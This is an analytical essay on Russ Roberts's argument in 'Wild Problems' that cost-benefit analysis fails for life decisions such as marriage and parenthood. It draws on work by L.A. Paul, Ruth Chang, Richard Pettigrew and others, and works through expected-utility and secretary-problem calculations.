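# Russ Roberts's "wild problems": decisions that cost-benefit analysis cannot handle

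## What is a wild problem, and why does Roberts say that cost-benefit analysis fails on it?

A wild problem is a major life decision whose outcomes people can't foresee and which shapes who they become. The usual examples are whether to marry, whether to have children, which career to follow and where to live. The term comes from *Wild Problems* (2022), by the American economist Russ Roberts. He argues that adding up costs and benefits, which is how economists approach most decisions, serves people badly for wild problems.

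Roberts earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago under Gary Becker, an economist best known for applying economics to marriage, children and other matters outside the market. He has hosted the podcast EconTalk since 2006 and became president of Shalem College, a liberal arts college in Jerusalem, in 2021. His argument about wild problems partly retracts a view he held for most of his career. He told the interviewer Sean Speer that Chicago regarded economics almost as a religion, good for all of life, and that he had long agreed.

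### Tame problems and the economist's method

Cost-benefit analysis means listing the gains and losses of each option, weighing them and comparing the totals. Decision theorists make the weighing exact with the notion of utility, a number standing for how much a person values an outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, they multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. The sum is the option's expected utility:

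EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The rule is to choose the option with the highest sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of how to choose sensible ways to reach one's goals.

Roberts calls a problem tame if it has a clear goal and data and analysis make steady progress on it. His example is how to drive from Toronto to Detroit. Suppose the highway is worth 100 to a driver when it is clear and 20 when it is jammed, while a slower back road is always worth 80. If the chance of a jam is 20%, the highway's expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, so the driver should take it. At 30% its expected value is 76, and the back road is better. The two routes are equal at 25%, so a driver with a traffic app that estimates the chance of a jam needs little else to choose between them. Roberts points out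 that there is no app for deciding whether to go to Detroit in the first place.

In the book, Roberts describes a wild problem as a fork in the road where the right path isn't obvious, the pleasures and pains of each path are hidden, and the choice shapes the chooser's identity, now and later. In a 2023 review for The Independent Review, the economist Michael Munger, a frequent guest on EconTalk, complains that Roberts never really defines wild problems. Munger says Roberts defines tame problems and treats whatever is left over as wild.

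That complaint is a little harsh, since Munger himself quotes the fork in the road, but it is partly right. When Dominic Pino of National Review asked for a definition, in *Russ Roberts Says There's More to Life Than Maximizing Utility* (2023), Roberts answered that a wild problem is one where the usual techniques of data and analysis are not much help. That definition makes it trivially true that cost-benefit analysis does badly on wild problems. The substantive claim is that marriage, parenthood and career are wild problems, and Roberts needs independent reasons for it.

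Munger adds that a wild problem is not necessarily a hard one, a point readers of the book could easily miss. Someone admitted to graduate school at both Stanford and Chicago can settle the wild problem of which to attend by flipping a coin. Moving there with all their belongings is a tame problem, though it takes much more effort. A problem is tame if the person choosing has a clear objective and would recognize failure, and wild if not.

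### Darwin's list and Franklin's weights

Roberts's main example is Charles Darwin, who in 1838, at 29, tried to decide on paper whether to marry. Two of his notes survive. One is mostly about money and work, including whether he could travel, afford to live in London, or tolerate a Cambridge professorship. The other, probably from July, sets "Marry" against "Not Marry". His reasons to marry were children, a constant companion and friend in old age, someone to look after the house, and music and conversation, though he noted the "terrible loss of time". His reasons to stay single were the freedom to go where he liked, the company of clever men at clubs, no compulsory visits to relatives, no expense and anxiety over children, and more money for books. Then he stopped listing reasons and wrote that it would be intolerable to spend his whole life working like a "neuter bee". He concluded that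 he should marry, adding "Q.E.D." as if he had proved it. He became engaged to his cousin Emma Wedgwood that November and married her in January 1839.

Roberts drew two lessons from Darwin's list when he spoke to the podcaster Tim Ferriss (*The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*). First, Darwin couldn't know what marriage is like from the inside, so he listed only what a bachelor can observe. Second, Darwin married even though the negatives on his list were larger and more numerous.

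The lesson about ignorance seems right. Darwin's decision not to go by the number of entries is less clear evidence against cost-benefit analysis, because a count doesn't show how much each entry mattered to him. His horror of a solitary old age is a cost of staying single, and he evidently gave it great weight. He even began the "Not Marry" column with it (no children, no one to care for him when old), then crossed the lines out. His editors think he probably did so because he had started with disadvantages where the advantages should go. One could fairly say that Darwin did a rough cost-benefit analysis in which one item outweighed a dozen others, and acted on the result.

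Benjamin Franklin had recommended this kind of weighing 66 years earlier, in a 1772 letter to Joseph Priestley. He wrote that difficult cases are difficult chiefly because the reasons on each side don't come to mind at the same time. His remedy was to write the reasons in two columns, estimate the weight of each, strike out those that balance and see which side has something left. He called this "Moral or Prudential Algebra".

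Roberts therefore raises a different objection to Franklin's method. He says a spouse or a career is a matrix, a table of good and bad qualities. Franklin's weights reduce that table to a scalar, a single number. Religion & Liberty Online's *Unlocking the Mystery of Your Wildest Problems* quotes Roberts as saying that the simplicity of such formulas is "a feature, but also a bug." How useful a scalar is depends on how much someone had to oversimplify to get it.

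### Three reasons

The statistician Justin Petrovich, reviewing the book, finds three reasons in it for distrusting the list. It helps to consider them separately, because one could be wrong even if the others are right.

One reason cost-benefit analysis fails is a failure of imagination. Roberts told Speer that a rough list of costs and benefits is frequently a step in the wrong direction, though most people assume it helps. His example is a young woman who strapped on a robot baby of eight or ten pounds to find out what motherhood was like. It woke at odd hours and needed feeding, so she learned something about broken sleep, but nothing about how a child changes a parent's sense of who they are, which Roberts thinks is most of what matters. If the costs of parenthood are easy to picture from outside and the benefits are not, the errors in a list will bias it towards staying childless rather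 than cancel out.

The economist Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib, doubts that surveys of actual parents would solve the problem. A survey might find that childless people in their thirties are happier on average, but the respondents may have reported a passing mood, or they may be happy because they can ski, which is irrelevant to someone who doesn't ski. Another survey might find that grandparents are the happiest of all. Better surveys could fix some of these problems. An average over many people is still evidence about any one of them, though it is weak evidence when people differ as much as they do here.

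The choice may also change what the chooser values, so it is unclear whether the list should record their preferences from before the choice or after it. Roberts calls this the vampire problem and takes it from the philosopher L.A. Paul.

The remaining reason is that people who list costs and benefits neglect flourishing, which means living well in a sense that includes integrity, purpose, dignity and virtue as well as pleasure. Roberts uses "narrow utilitarianism" for deciding by expected day-to-day pleasures and pains, and he thinks list-makers slide into it because they can measure those. He compares them to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is good there, although he dropped them somewhere else. Roberts accepts that parents may have more unhappy days than happy ones, but he thinks many of them would change nothing and that they are not making a mistake.

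### Can utility include flourishing?

An economist can reply that nothing in expected utility theory restricts utility to pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary authors treat an outcome as including any fact about the chooser's situation that matters to the chooser, so dignity counts if the chooser cares about it. On this view, Roberts has refuted narrow utilitarianism but not expected utility theory.

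*The Economics of Life*, a review in Law & Liberty, goes further and asks who the narrow utilitarians are supposed to be, since even economists don't treat every relationship as a question of what's in it for them. Roberts does have some evidence. He once asked about 120 high-school students of advanced economics what to do with a wallet found on the street when nobody is looking, and almost all of them said that, according to economics, you should keep it. Their answers show what bright students think economics recommends, but not how they would make a decision like choosing a husband.

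Roberts conceded to Pino that one can put satisfaction and principle into a utility function, and that he used to do it as an academic, but he said "you're kind of fooling yourself" if you think this is progress. He gives several reasons, some better than others.

Roberts says that a utility function broad enough to cover everything loses its predictive power. If returning the wallet and keeping it both count as maximizing utility, the theory rules out no behavior. This is a fair complaint about economics as a science of behavior, but it applies less obviously to a method for making decisions, which doesn't have to predict what anyone will do. A better version of the complaint starts from the view, held by many economists, that utility only summarizes a person's preferences. Someone who can't decide whether to have a child doesn't yet have the preference that utility would summarize, so it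 can't guide them. To be useful, utility would have to measure something that exists before the decision, such as strength of desire, and it is unclear whether dignity and free evenings can be measured on one scale.

Roberts also says that some things are worth more than any amount of pleasure. His example is his mother's 90th birthday party, which was in Memphis, a long way from Jerusalem. Taken literally, this contradicts the standard theory, in which no outcome has infinite value, and it is very hard to live by. If the party were worth infinitely more than any pleasure, then the smallest reduction in the risk of missing it would be worth any sacrifice of pleasure, and Roberts should have flown out weeks early. He also admits that he might have stayed in Jerusalem if his wife had been receiving an honor, and describes this as two infinite values in conflict. Calling both values infinite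 doesn't help him choose between them. The example does show that he went because he thought he should, and that he isn't inclined to reconsider whenever he finds something more enjoyable to do.

The remaining objection to cost-benefit analysis is that reducing each option to a single number discards information. This objection works only if there are options that no set of numbers can rank correctly. Every decision discards information, since in the end the chooser either marries or doesn't, and numbers that ranked the options correctly would keep all the information the decision needed.

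### Parity

The philosopher Ruth Chang has long argued that two options can be such that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. In her main argument, restated in Chang (2017), *Hard Choices*, someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and judges that neither tastes better. Whipped cream would improve the pie, but the taster may still judge the improved pie neither better nor worse than the sorbet. If the sorbet and the plain pie had been exactly equal, any improvement to the pie should have made it better than the sorbet.

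If each dessert has a single utility and neither sorbet nor pie has the higher one, then u(sorbet) = u(pie). Adding cream makes u(pie with cream) greater than u(pie), and therefore greater than u(sorbet). But the taster denies that pie with cream is better than sorbet, so no assignment of single numbers fits all three judgments. The same seems to be true of careers. A slightly higher salary at the law firm is unlikely to settle the choice for someone torn between philosophy and law.

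Chang calls this relation parity. Two options are on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang (2005) notes in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that standard expected utility theory has no room for parity, because one real number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. If life choices are often like this, Roberts is right that a single number misrepresents them, and including flourishing in the utility function does not solve the problem.

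But parity supports Roberts's case less than he might want. His matrix argument, taken alone, shows only that a partner's kindness and intelligence have no common unit. Chang is clear that lacking a common unit is not enough to put two options on a par. No unit measures an apple pie against a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement is obviously better. Nor does parity make the list useless. A thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a generous slice of pie, so one has to look at the quantities to find out whether two options are on a par.

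One possible repair to the method comes from the philosopher Joshua Gert, who proposed giving each item a range of values, say 3 to 5, and calling one item better only when its whole range lies above the other's. This allows sorbet and pie to have overlapping ranges, so that neither is better. But it also oddly implies that pie with a little cream is no better than plain pie, since their ranges overlap too. Chang rejects Gert's rule and doubts that any model built on ranges fully captures parity.

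Parity is disputed. In *Parity and Comparability*, Henrik Andersson objects that Chang begs the question when she infers that the options are still comparable. Others think it is indeterminate which option is better. Neither criticism undermines Roberts's argument, because a single precise number fails on those views too.

Roberts should worry about a rival explanation, which is that one option really is better and the chooser can't tell which. Chang answers that people are the authority on how a dessert tastes to them right now, so they have nothing left to find out. She then extends the conclusion to larger choices. The extension is weakest for marriage and children, because nobody has that kind of authority on how things will be in twenty years. Roberts's first complaint about Darwin was that Darwin had no idea what marriage was like. If that is right, Darwin's difficulty in ranking the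 two lives may have come from not knowing enough about one of them, and it is not evidence that they were on a par.

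## Does a change in preferences defeat rational calculation?

L.A. Paul, the source of Roberts's vampire problem, argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't evaluate some experiences in advance, and that these experiences often change the preferences people would use to evaluate them. On her view, questioning husbands would not have been enough for Darwin to evaluate marriage.

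### The vampire case

Paul opens the book with a one-time offer to become a vampire, and retells it in *Vampires and life decisions*, a post for Oxford University Press. The change is painless and permanent. Vampires are strong, look fantastic in everything, drink the blood of humanely farmed animals and sleep in coffins. All your friends have already accepted. They say they would never go back, but they can't explain to a human what being a vampire is like.

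Anyone who tries to calculate the expected utility of accepting runs into two problems. One is that they have no utility to assign to life as a vampire. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it. Her example is Mary, from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until she leaves, she doesn't know what it is like to see red. Paul (2015) adds in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that she also doesn't know whether red will delight or terrify her, so she can't say what leaving the room is worth to her.

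Decision theorists have rules for people who can't estimate probabilities, but those rules don't help Mary. Under maximin, for example, a person picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner in an unfamiliar Midwestern restaurant might use it to order the steak and avoid the seafood. The rule works because the diner has eaten chewy seafood and knows how bad it is. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite can't say how it compares with marmalade, so they can't use the rule to choose between them.

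The other problem is that becoming a vampire would change the chooser's core preferences, which Paul calls personal transformation. Someone who finds blood disgusting would become someone who enjoys it. Even a chooser who knew everything about vampire life would still have to decide whether to go by the human's preferences or the vampire's. Paul calls an experience transformative when it changes people in both ways.

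Paul thinks having a first child is usually an experience of this kind. Before having a child, nobody has held their own newborn, and babysitting doesn't produce the hormonal changes that mothers and fathers go through. Having a child also changes what most people care about. Paul concludes that nobody can rationally choose to have a child, or to remain childless, on the basis of what they think it would be like. She doesn't say that having children is irrational. A farmer who wants an heir, for example, has a different basis for choosing, though Paul warns that the experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh such a reason.

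The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already described the change in preferences in her 2006 paper "Big Decisions". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she held that big decisions affect a person's core beliefs and desires, are irrevocable, and leave the person in some sense a different person. She concluded that such decisions aren't subject to rationality. Villiger (2024), in a review article also called *Transformative Experience*, credits Paul with connecting this kind of change to the problem of not knowing what an experience is like.

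### What can a childless person know?

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman thinks Paul is wrong about parenthood. Harman (2015) writes in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that she sometimes had parental feelings for her sister, who is seven years younger. She also watched a close friend raise a first baby, and loved that baby. When she had her own child, loving it felt much as she had imagined. Harman grants that nobody knows in advance which kind of parenthood they will get, since the baby may sleep badly or the mother may become depressed. But this is ordinary uncertainty, which expected utility theory can handle if people know roughly what each possibility would be like.

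The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two similar points. Meena Krishnamurthy suggests that babysitting, or even raising a cat, has some things in common with parenting. Amy Kind thinks that imagining parenthood is harder than imagining a first evening of babysitting, but not different in kind, so a person with a good enough imagination could work up from imagining babysitting to imagining parenthood.

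Paul answers that Harman may already have had the relevant experience, in which case having her own child wasn't transformative for her. This preserves Paul's definition, but it gives the critics most of what they wanted. If whether parenthood is transformative depends on a person's history, each prospective parent has to ask how close their own experience has come, and the answer will be a matter of degree. In Paul's favor, Harman learned how good her guess was only after the birth. Someone else with a younger sister and a friend's baby to love might have been badly surprised.

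The philosopher Jenann Ismael also thinks that this kind of ignorance comes in degrees. Ismael (2019) argues in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* that choosing between Tucson and New York, or deciding whether to marry, is not much like tasting Vegemite, because people can imagine much of what these choices would be like. Paul (2019), in her *Reply to Symposiasts*, agrees that people should train their imaginations but doubts that it will help them much. She invites skeptics to tell a Vietnam veteran that they know what the war was like because they saw a graphic film about it.

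The veteran would be right to object, but a chooser needs only an estimate good enough to rank two options, which takes much less than a veteran's knowledge. Villiger cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their own feelings no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones. If that holds up, it is hard to see why transformative choices should be a special case. However, people's forecasts could be equally poor in both cases, so the finding gives little support to making lists of pros and cons.

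Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, argues that people can reasonably predict whether parenthood will be good or bad for them without imagining what it feels like. They can combine what they know about parenthood with what they know about themselves. For example, supertasters have unusually many and sensitive taste buds and tend to dislike strong flavors, so a supertaster can predict that she won't enjoy Vegemite even if she has no idea how it tastes. If what parenthood feels like outweighs everything else, as Paul suggests, then people only need to know whether that feeling will be good or bad.

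This last step is unjustified because a childless life may be good too, and someone can know that parenthood would be good without knowing which is better. Sharadin could take "good" to mean "better than staying childless", but then the prediction requires comparing two whole lives, which is much harder than making a prediction about Vegemite.

### Testimony and surveys

Harman's second reply works even if nobody can imagine parenthood. She describes a box that many people have opened. They all report an amazing experience that they can't describe, are glad they opened it, and seem to have had more fulfilling lives since. It is rational to open the box. Similarly, a trusted adviser might tell a woman who can't picture motherhood that the great majority of people with her personality and circumstances have richer lives as parents. Harman thinks that could be a good basis for having a child.

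I think the box settles the narrow point that someone can know an experience is worth having without knowing what it is like.

Paul largely concedes the point, writing that expert advice "solves the value gap problem". She still objects to the way a person who relies on that advice decides. Becoming a parent often means giving up something dear, such as a career, and she thinks that knowing the life one is choosing helps one understand why the sacrifice is worth making. A choice made on other people's word is not authentic, in her sense, because the chooser hasn't assigned the values themselves. That is a serious concern, but it is no longer an argument that the choice is irrational.

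Paul's best example is Anne, who has always thought a child would make her miserable but has one anyway because the statistics favor it. Anne's choice does look bizarre, but her dread is itself evidence about how she would fare, and a sensible adviser would look for figures on parents who had felt the same dread. Paul replied in 2015 that researchers didn't have figures that detailed.

The figures they did have were not encouraging for prospective parents. Paul cites work by the sociologists Ranae Evenson and Robin Simon from 2005 and 2008, in which no group of parents reported higher emotional well-being than people without children, whether grouped by income, marital status, gender, race or education. This included parents whose children had left home. A 2013 paper by Katherine Nelson and colleagues found that fathers reported higher life satisfaction than childless men, but mothers did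 not report higher satisfaction than childless women. These studies are old, and they compare parents with other people. Someone deciding whether to have children needs to know how the same person would fare with and without them. Harman adds that what makes parenthood valuable has little to do with everyday happiness, which is close to Roberts's point about flourishing.

The philosopher Sarah Moss has raised a further difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with childbirth. Suppose half of women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know whether her own chance is 50%. Prospective parents may be in the same position because of some trait nobody has thought to ask about.

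Moss's point would defeat calculation only if people had to know the odds before they could choose rationally, and expected utility theory doesn't require that. A woman who doesn't know which group she belongs to can reasonably start from the overall figure and revise it as she learns more. But if the groups differ as much as they do here, she should be wary of relying on a small difference.

### Preferences that the choice creates

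Better information would not solve the vampire problem, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew found when deciding whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew (2018) reports in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that he had struggled with the decision for over a decade. He values time with his friends, and a child would leave him less of it, but he had watched friends become parents and come to value time with their child more. He had a fair idea of how his own values might change, but he didn't know whether to decide by his current values or the ones he might acquire.

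One answer is that people should always use the preferences they have now. According to Villiger, the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs points out that standard decision theory requires this, so transformative choices are just choices with a great deal of uncertainty. But following this rule can lead to odd choices. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension now and receive a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He loves theme parks but expects to have lost the taste by then. If he counts only his present taste for them, he should pay. A defender of the standard theory can say that Erik also cares now about whether his older self has a good time. That is probably true, but Erik then has to consider his future preferences and decide how much they count.

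Relying on the later preferences is no better. Paul observes that people seem very content after a frontal lobotomy, and nobody thinks this is a good reason to have one. If an experience makes people approve of it, their approval is poor evidence that it was right for the person they were before.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein met the same difficulty in public policy. He and the economist Richard Thaler had proposed that governments may nudge people towards a choice if those people would judge themselves better off for it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes how Paul and Sunstein later worried that some nudges would pass this test only because they lead to experiences that change people's values. Harman sees a related problem with asking parents whether they are glad they had children. A mother may reasonably be glad that the child she loves exists, even if her own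 life would have gone better without children.

In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977), the Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, who taught Roberts, proposed treating tastes as stable and explaining changes in behavior by changes in costs and skills. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at appreciating it, so each hour brings more enjoyment and they listen more, even though their taste for enjoyment hasn't changed. One could likewise describe parents as people who always wanted love and purpose and have become much better at getting them from a child. On this account, their preferences are the same before and after they have a child, so the vampire problem disappears.

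This is plausible for music. As a general solution, it has the weakness Roberts finds in broad utility functions, since an economist can redescribe almost any change of heart this way afterwards. It also doesn't help much beforehand, because a childless person still has to guess how good they would become at enjoying parenthood, which is the sort of thing Paul says they can't know.

### Weighing present and future selves

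Pettigrew's solution is to count both sets of preferences. In a 2021 Open for Debate post with the same title as his book, he suggests that a person is something like a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The present self decides for the collective and owes the other selves some consideration, but it may give its own values a bit more weight.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Someone now rates childlessness 6 and parenthood 4. If they had a child, their preferences would change, and the parent they became would rate parenthood 9. Let w be the weight on the present self and 1 − w the weight on the parent. Parenthood then scores:

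4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

If they stay childless, their preferences don't change, so childlessness scores 6 whatever the weights. Parenthood scores higher if 9 − 5w is greater than 6, so w must be below 0.6.

Pettigrew also allows for uncertainty about whether the preferences will change. Suppose the two selves get equal weight, so that parenthood scores 6.5 if the change happens and 4 if it doesn't. If the probability of the change is p, the expected score is 6.5p + 4(1 − p), which exceeds 6 only when p is above 0.8. Surveys of how parents' values shift could help estimate p, so this part of the problem is fairly tractable.

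Choosing the weights is harder. Pettigrew argues that people must give some weight to their future selves, because the decision affects those selves, and perhaps also to past selves who made sacrifices. He admits that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room", and his theory permits a range of weights. In the example, someone who gives the present self a weight of 0.5 should have the child, but someone who gives it 0.7 shouldn't. The parent might also disagree with the childless person about what the weights should have been.

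There is a further problem with the 9. Utility has no natural unit. If one halves every number on the parent's scale, the parent will still make exactly the same choices, so 4.5 represents their preferences as well as 9 does. But it changes the result completely:

| Weight on present self | Parenthood, if the parent's rating is 9 | Parenthood, if the parent's rating is 4.5 | Childlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
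| 0.3 | 7.5 | 4.35 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 4.25 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 4.20 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.10 | 6 |

With the halved scale, parenthood never wins, even if the present self gets no weight. To use Pettigrew's method, then, people need a common scale for the two selves, and their preferences alone don't supply one. They might use something both selves care about equally, such as avoiding a migraine, as the unit. But they would need a further argument to show that avoiding a migraine matters as much to a parent as it did before the child was born.

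The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Pettigrew's attempt to put the preferences of a person's different selves on a common scale, and says it is an open question whether any such comparison succeeds. It also reports Paul's objection that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people, when the difficulty was to see them as oneself. The objection has some force, but the need for a common scale is the more damaging problem, because without one the method gives no answer even to someone willing to treat their future selves like other people.

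### Choosing to find out

Paul recommends that people instead decide by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. On this view, someone who chooses parenthood does so to find out what that life is like, whether it turns out well or badly, and someone who declines chooses to keep their present life and self. Paul thinks this explains why it is wrong to tell childless people that they have failed to see what is good for them. They may accept that they would be happier as parents and still prefer to stay who they are.

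Villiger says Paul's proposal has won little support, and gives three objections. First, if the unknown feel of parenthood can outweigh every other consideration, it should be able to outweigh the value of discovery too. Second, it is unclear what sort of value discovery has. If the value lies in the experience, nobody can know it in advance, and if it doesn't, Paul has given no reason to rank it above the other considerations she set aside. Third, the proposal is little help to someone choosing between two transformative options, such as emigrating and having a child, since both offer discovery. Paul would presumably reply that such a person should ask which life they want to discover more, but this is close to the question they started with.

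Roberts agrees with Paul that nobody can learn from outside what having a child is like, and that a child changes the person who has to judge the outcome. He disagrees with her about what matters in the choice. Paul values discovery, whatever one finds, while Roberts emphasizes flourishing, which gives people a reason to prefer becoming one sort of person to becoming another. Sometimes a person already has such a reason. Pettigrew describes a man called Giang who values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. Giang can decide, based on what he wants now, to spend time with a more playful friend, knowing it will change him.

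Roberts's view is harder to defend when the present self has no such wish. He trusts parents who wouldn't undo their choice, but Paul's vampires wouldn't undo theirs either. To show that the parents are right, Roberts needs a standard for a good life that doesn't depend on the preferences parenthood gave them. Flourishing could be that standard, but then people could use it to compare life with and without children, and it would matter less whether they counted their preferences from before or after the change. Relying on flourishing would therefore weaken the vampire problem as a separate reason to distrust calculation.

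## What does Roberts advise instead, and does the advice hold up?

Roberts replaces the list with rules of thumb, not a formula for flourishing. He told Ferriss that when people facing a decision wrote to ask for early copies of the book, he warned them it wasn't an algorithm. Some of the rules are about what to keep out of the calculation, and others are about finding out more before deciding.

### Principles before trade-offs

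One rule is to "privilege your principles", which means deciding what a principle requires before considering the costs of following it. Someone who finds a wallet should return it without estimating the chance of getting caught. Roberts told Pino that the interesting case is a finder who wouldn't feel guilty about keeping the money, because a cost-benefit analysis then has no guilt to count. This finder may still aspire to be a better person, and Roberts calls acting on that "a commitment to an ideal" rather than an investment in future pleasure.

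Munger defends the rule in The Independent Review as a guard against self-serving reasoning. He quotes Adam Smith, who thought a man often becomes a villain the moment he begins to "chicane", or quibble, about whether a particular violation does any harm. Munger's example is an affair with a friend's willing spouse. A list of pros and cons would include "We won't get caught" and "Marriage is an archaic institution", and a clever person can always think of enough entries to justify the affair. Someone who habitually keeps promises never starts the list. Following Aristotle, Munger thinks people acquire such habits by practice, so returning one wallet makes it easier to return the next.

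This is a good argument about wallets and affairs, where the temptation is strong and the right answer is fairly clear. But the right path in a wild problem isn't supposed to be obvious. Religious people may have a principle that settles some large questions, and Roberts says keeping the Jewish Sabbath spares him from deliberating about Friday-night concerts. Someone choosing between two honest careers, or deciding whether to have a child, often has no such principle.

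Principles can also conflict, as in Roberts's example of his mother's birthday and an honor for his wife, and most people would settle such a conflict by weighing how much each side matters. Roberts could reply that he is only ranking two duties, since a person can put spouse before parent every time without asking how much is at stake. But few people would stick to that ranking if the honor were a minor certificate and the mother were dying. Smith's worry applies here too, because someone who would rather skip a funeral can always find a duty to their colleagues.

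The rule does survive in a narrower form, as advice not to let convenience outweigh a duty.

### The person one wants to become

Roberts also recommends making choices based on the sort of person one wants to be. He thinks people can become that person by acting like them. He illustrates this with "The Happy Hypocrite", Max Beerbohm's 1897 story about a rake who wears a saint's mask to win a woman's love and finds, when it comes off, that his face has grown to match. Boris Smus, in his notes on the book, calls the story ridiculous. The story is a fairy tale, but the claim that people grow into roles they practice is plausible.

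Roberts's main example is his own move to Jerusalem to run Shalem College. He and his wife asked whether this was what they were meant to do. They also did some ordinary forecasting. He told Speer that he doubts he would have moved to Bulgaria for a similar job, so he did consider day-to-day drawbacks, at least to rule out options that would have been miserable. His method is more moderate than the book's attack on cost-benefit analysis might suggest.

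People choose whom to become using the values they have now. Roberts points out that people without children look at a minivan in horror, while parents wonder if they can get a bigger one. A childless person describing their ideal future self is unlikely to describe someone who wants a bigger minivan, so the rule may have the same bias against unfamiliar lives as Darwin's list.

A defender could say that aspirations should be broader than that. Wanting to be generous or dependable will probably survive parenthood better than a taste in cars. But people can be generous with or without children, so an aspiration that broad may not help them decide whether to have children.

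### Penelope's suitors

Another of Roberts's rules is to stop looking for the best option. He introduces it with the secretary problem. Suppose 100 candidates appear in random order. The searcher can rank each one against those already seen, but must accept or reject each one on the spot and can't go back. To have the greatest chance of getting the best of the 100, the searcher should pass over the first 37 and then take the next one who beats them all. For N candidates, the searcher should pass over the first N/e, where e is about 2.718, according to Communications of the ACM. The chance of success is about 1/e, or 37%.

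The calculation for 100 candidates is short. The best candidate has a 1 in 100 chance of being in any given position. If they are in position k, somewhere after the 37th, the searcher reaches them only if the best of the k − 1 earlier candidates was among the first 37. The chance of that is 37/(k − 1). Adding up positions 38 to 100 gives:

P = (1/100) × (37/37 + 37/38 + … + 37/99) ≈ 0.37

There is also a 37% chance that the best candidate was among the first 37. In that case nobody later can beat them all, so the searcher ends up with the last candidate or with no one. In the remaining 26% of cases, the searcher accepts someone who beats the first 37 but isn't the best.

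Roberts applies this to Penelope, who in the *Odyssey* has 108 suitors in her house while her husband is away. He told Ferriss that she should use the first 37 as a benchmark. That is the right number for 100 suitors, but for 108 it is 40.

Most of the assumptions don't hold in courtship. People don't know how many partners they will meet, they don't meet them in random order, and the person they choose may say no. Former partners are sometimes still available. Penelope's suitors are all in her house at once, so she doesn't have to judge them in sequence.

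The strangest assumption is that only the best suitor counts, so the second-best is worth no more than the worst. Suppose instead that suitors' quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, that Penelope can still only rank them, and that she wants as good a husband as possible on average. If there are 100 suitors and she takes the last one when nobody earlier qualifies, her husband's quality averages about 80 if she passes over the first 37 and about 90 if she passes over only the first 9. Someone who gives up on finding the best should therefore search much less. This is close to Roberts's advice, although here it comes from a calculation.

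Roberts goes further and says there is no best partner to find. Petrovich quotes his conclusion that "the quest for the best is a mistake", which applies his matrix argument to spouses. He advises instead finding someone you respect, enjoy being with, can talk to forever, can trust with your secrets, and have some chemistry with, and asking that person to marry you.

This is what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means setting a standard and accepting the first option that meets it. It is sensible advice for someone who keeps looking because the next person might be slightly better. But it leaves open how high to set the standard, and a high standard can keep a person single just as searching for the best can.

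### Trying things out, and leaving fences up

Roberts takes his advice about experimenting from Bill Belichick, who coached the New England Patriots football team when the book appeared. Roberts admits he is guessing, but he thinks Belichick often traded an early pick in the draft of college players for several later ones because he knew he couldn't predict who would succeed. Belichick could then keep the players who did well and cut the rest.

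Some invented numbers show why this might work. If an early pick has a 30% chance of becoming a good player and a late pick has a 15% chance, three late picks give a 1 − 0.85³ = 39% chance of finding at least one. The advantage depends on being able to drop the failures easily. Roberts therefore tells people to try many things, as long as they aren't too hard to leave.

He adds that someone who goes to law school and hates it hasn't made a mistake, because they couldn't have known they would hate it. That is too generous to a student who never asked a lawyer about the work, but he is right that a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision.

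The advice works well for jobs, hobbies and perhaps cities. It fails for having children, since nobody can try parenthood and then undo it. Roberts accepts that trade-offs become more serious when leaving is harder, but this means the advice helps least where the stakes are highest. It also fits marriage awkwardly, because Roberts thinks a marriage should be more of a covenant than a contract, and a couple who live together while keeping the freedom to leave are not testing a covenant. Even a fair trial may teach people little. Roberts had visited Israel about a dozen times before he moved there, and he still underestimated how hard it would be to live in a different culture.

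When people can't experiment, they can rely on what earlier generations learned. Roberts cites the English writer G.K. Chesterton's parable of a reformer who wants to remove a fence because he sees no use for it. Chesterton says the reformer should leave it alone until he finds out why somebody put it there, and Roberts applies this to norms that seem pointless. Munger extends the idea to moral feelings, which he thinks evolution shaped to keep people from bad choices. He therefore thinks a strong sense that something is wrong deserves respect, even from someone who can't explain it.

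The parable is a reason for caution, but it offers no guidance once people know what the fence was for. Roberts says that people used to have children partly so that the children would milk the cows and look after their parents in old age. A couple who have pensions and don't farm can understand those reasons and see that they don't apply to them. They may have other reasons to have children, but the parable doesn't provide any.

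### Platitudes, and a missing framework

Petrovich complains that the last third of the book "devolves into self-help advice" and at its worst offers "paltry platitudes and tired cliches". His examples include "Test-drive the car" and "Embrace the opportunities that make your heart sing".

The best reply is that people forget obvious things when those things matter. Roberts told Speer that it is easy to skip the funeral of a friend's grandparent because of a meeting, even for someone who knows the funeral matters more. A reminder can help that person without telling them anything new. The Spectator's *Living one's best life*, a friendlier review, likewise recommends the book to people who enjoy old wisdom and warns off anyone looking for new ideas.

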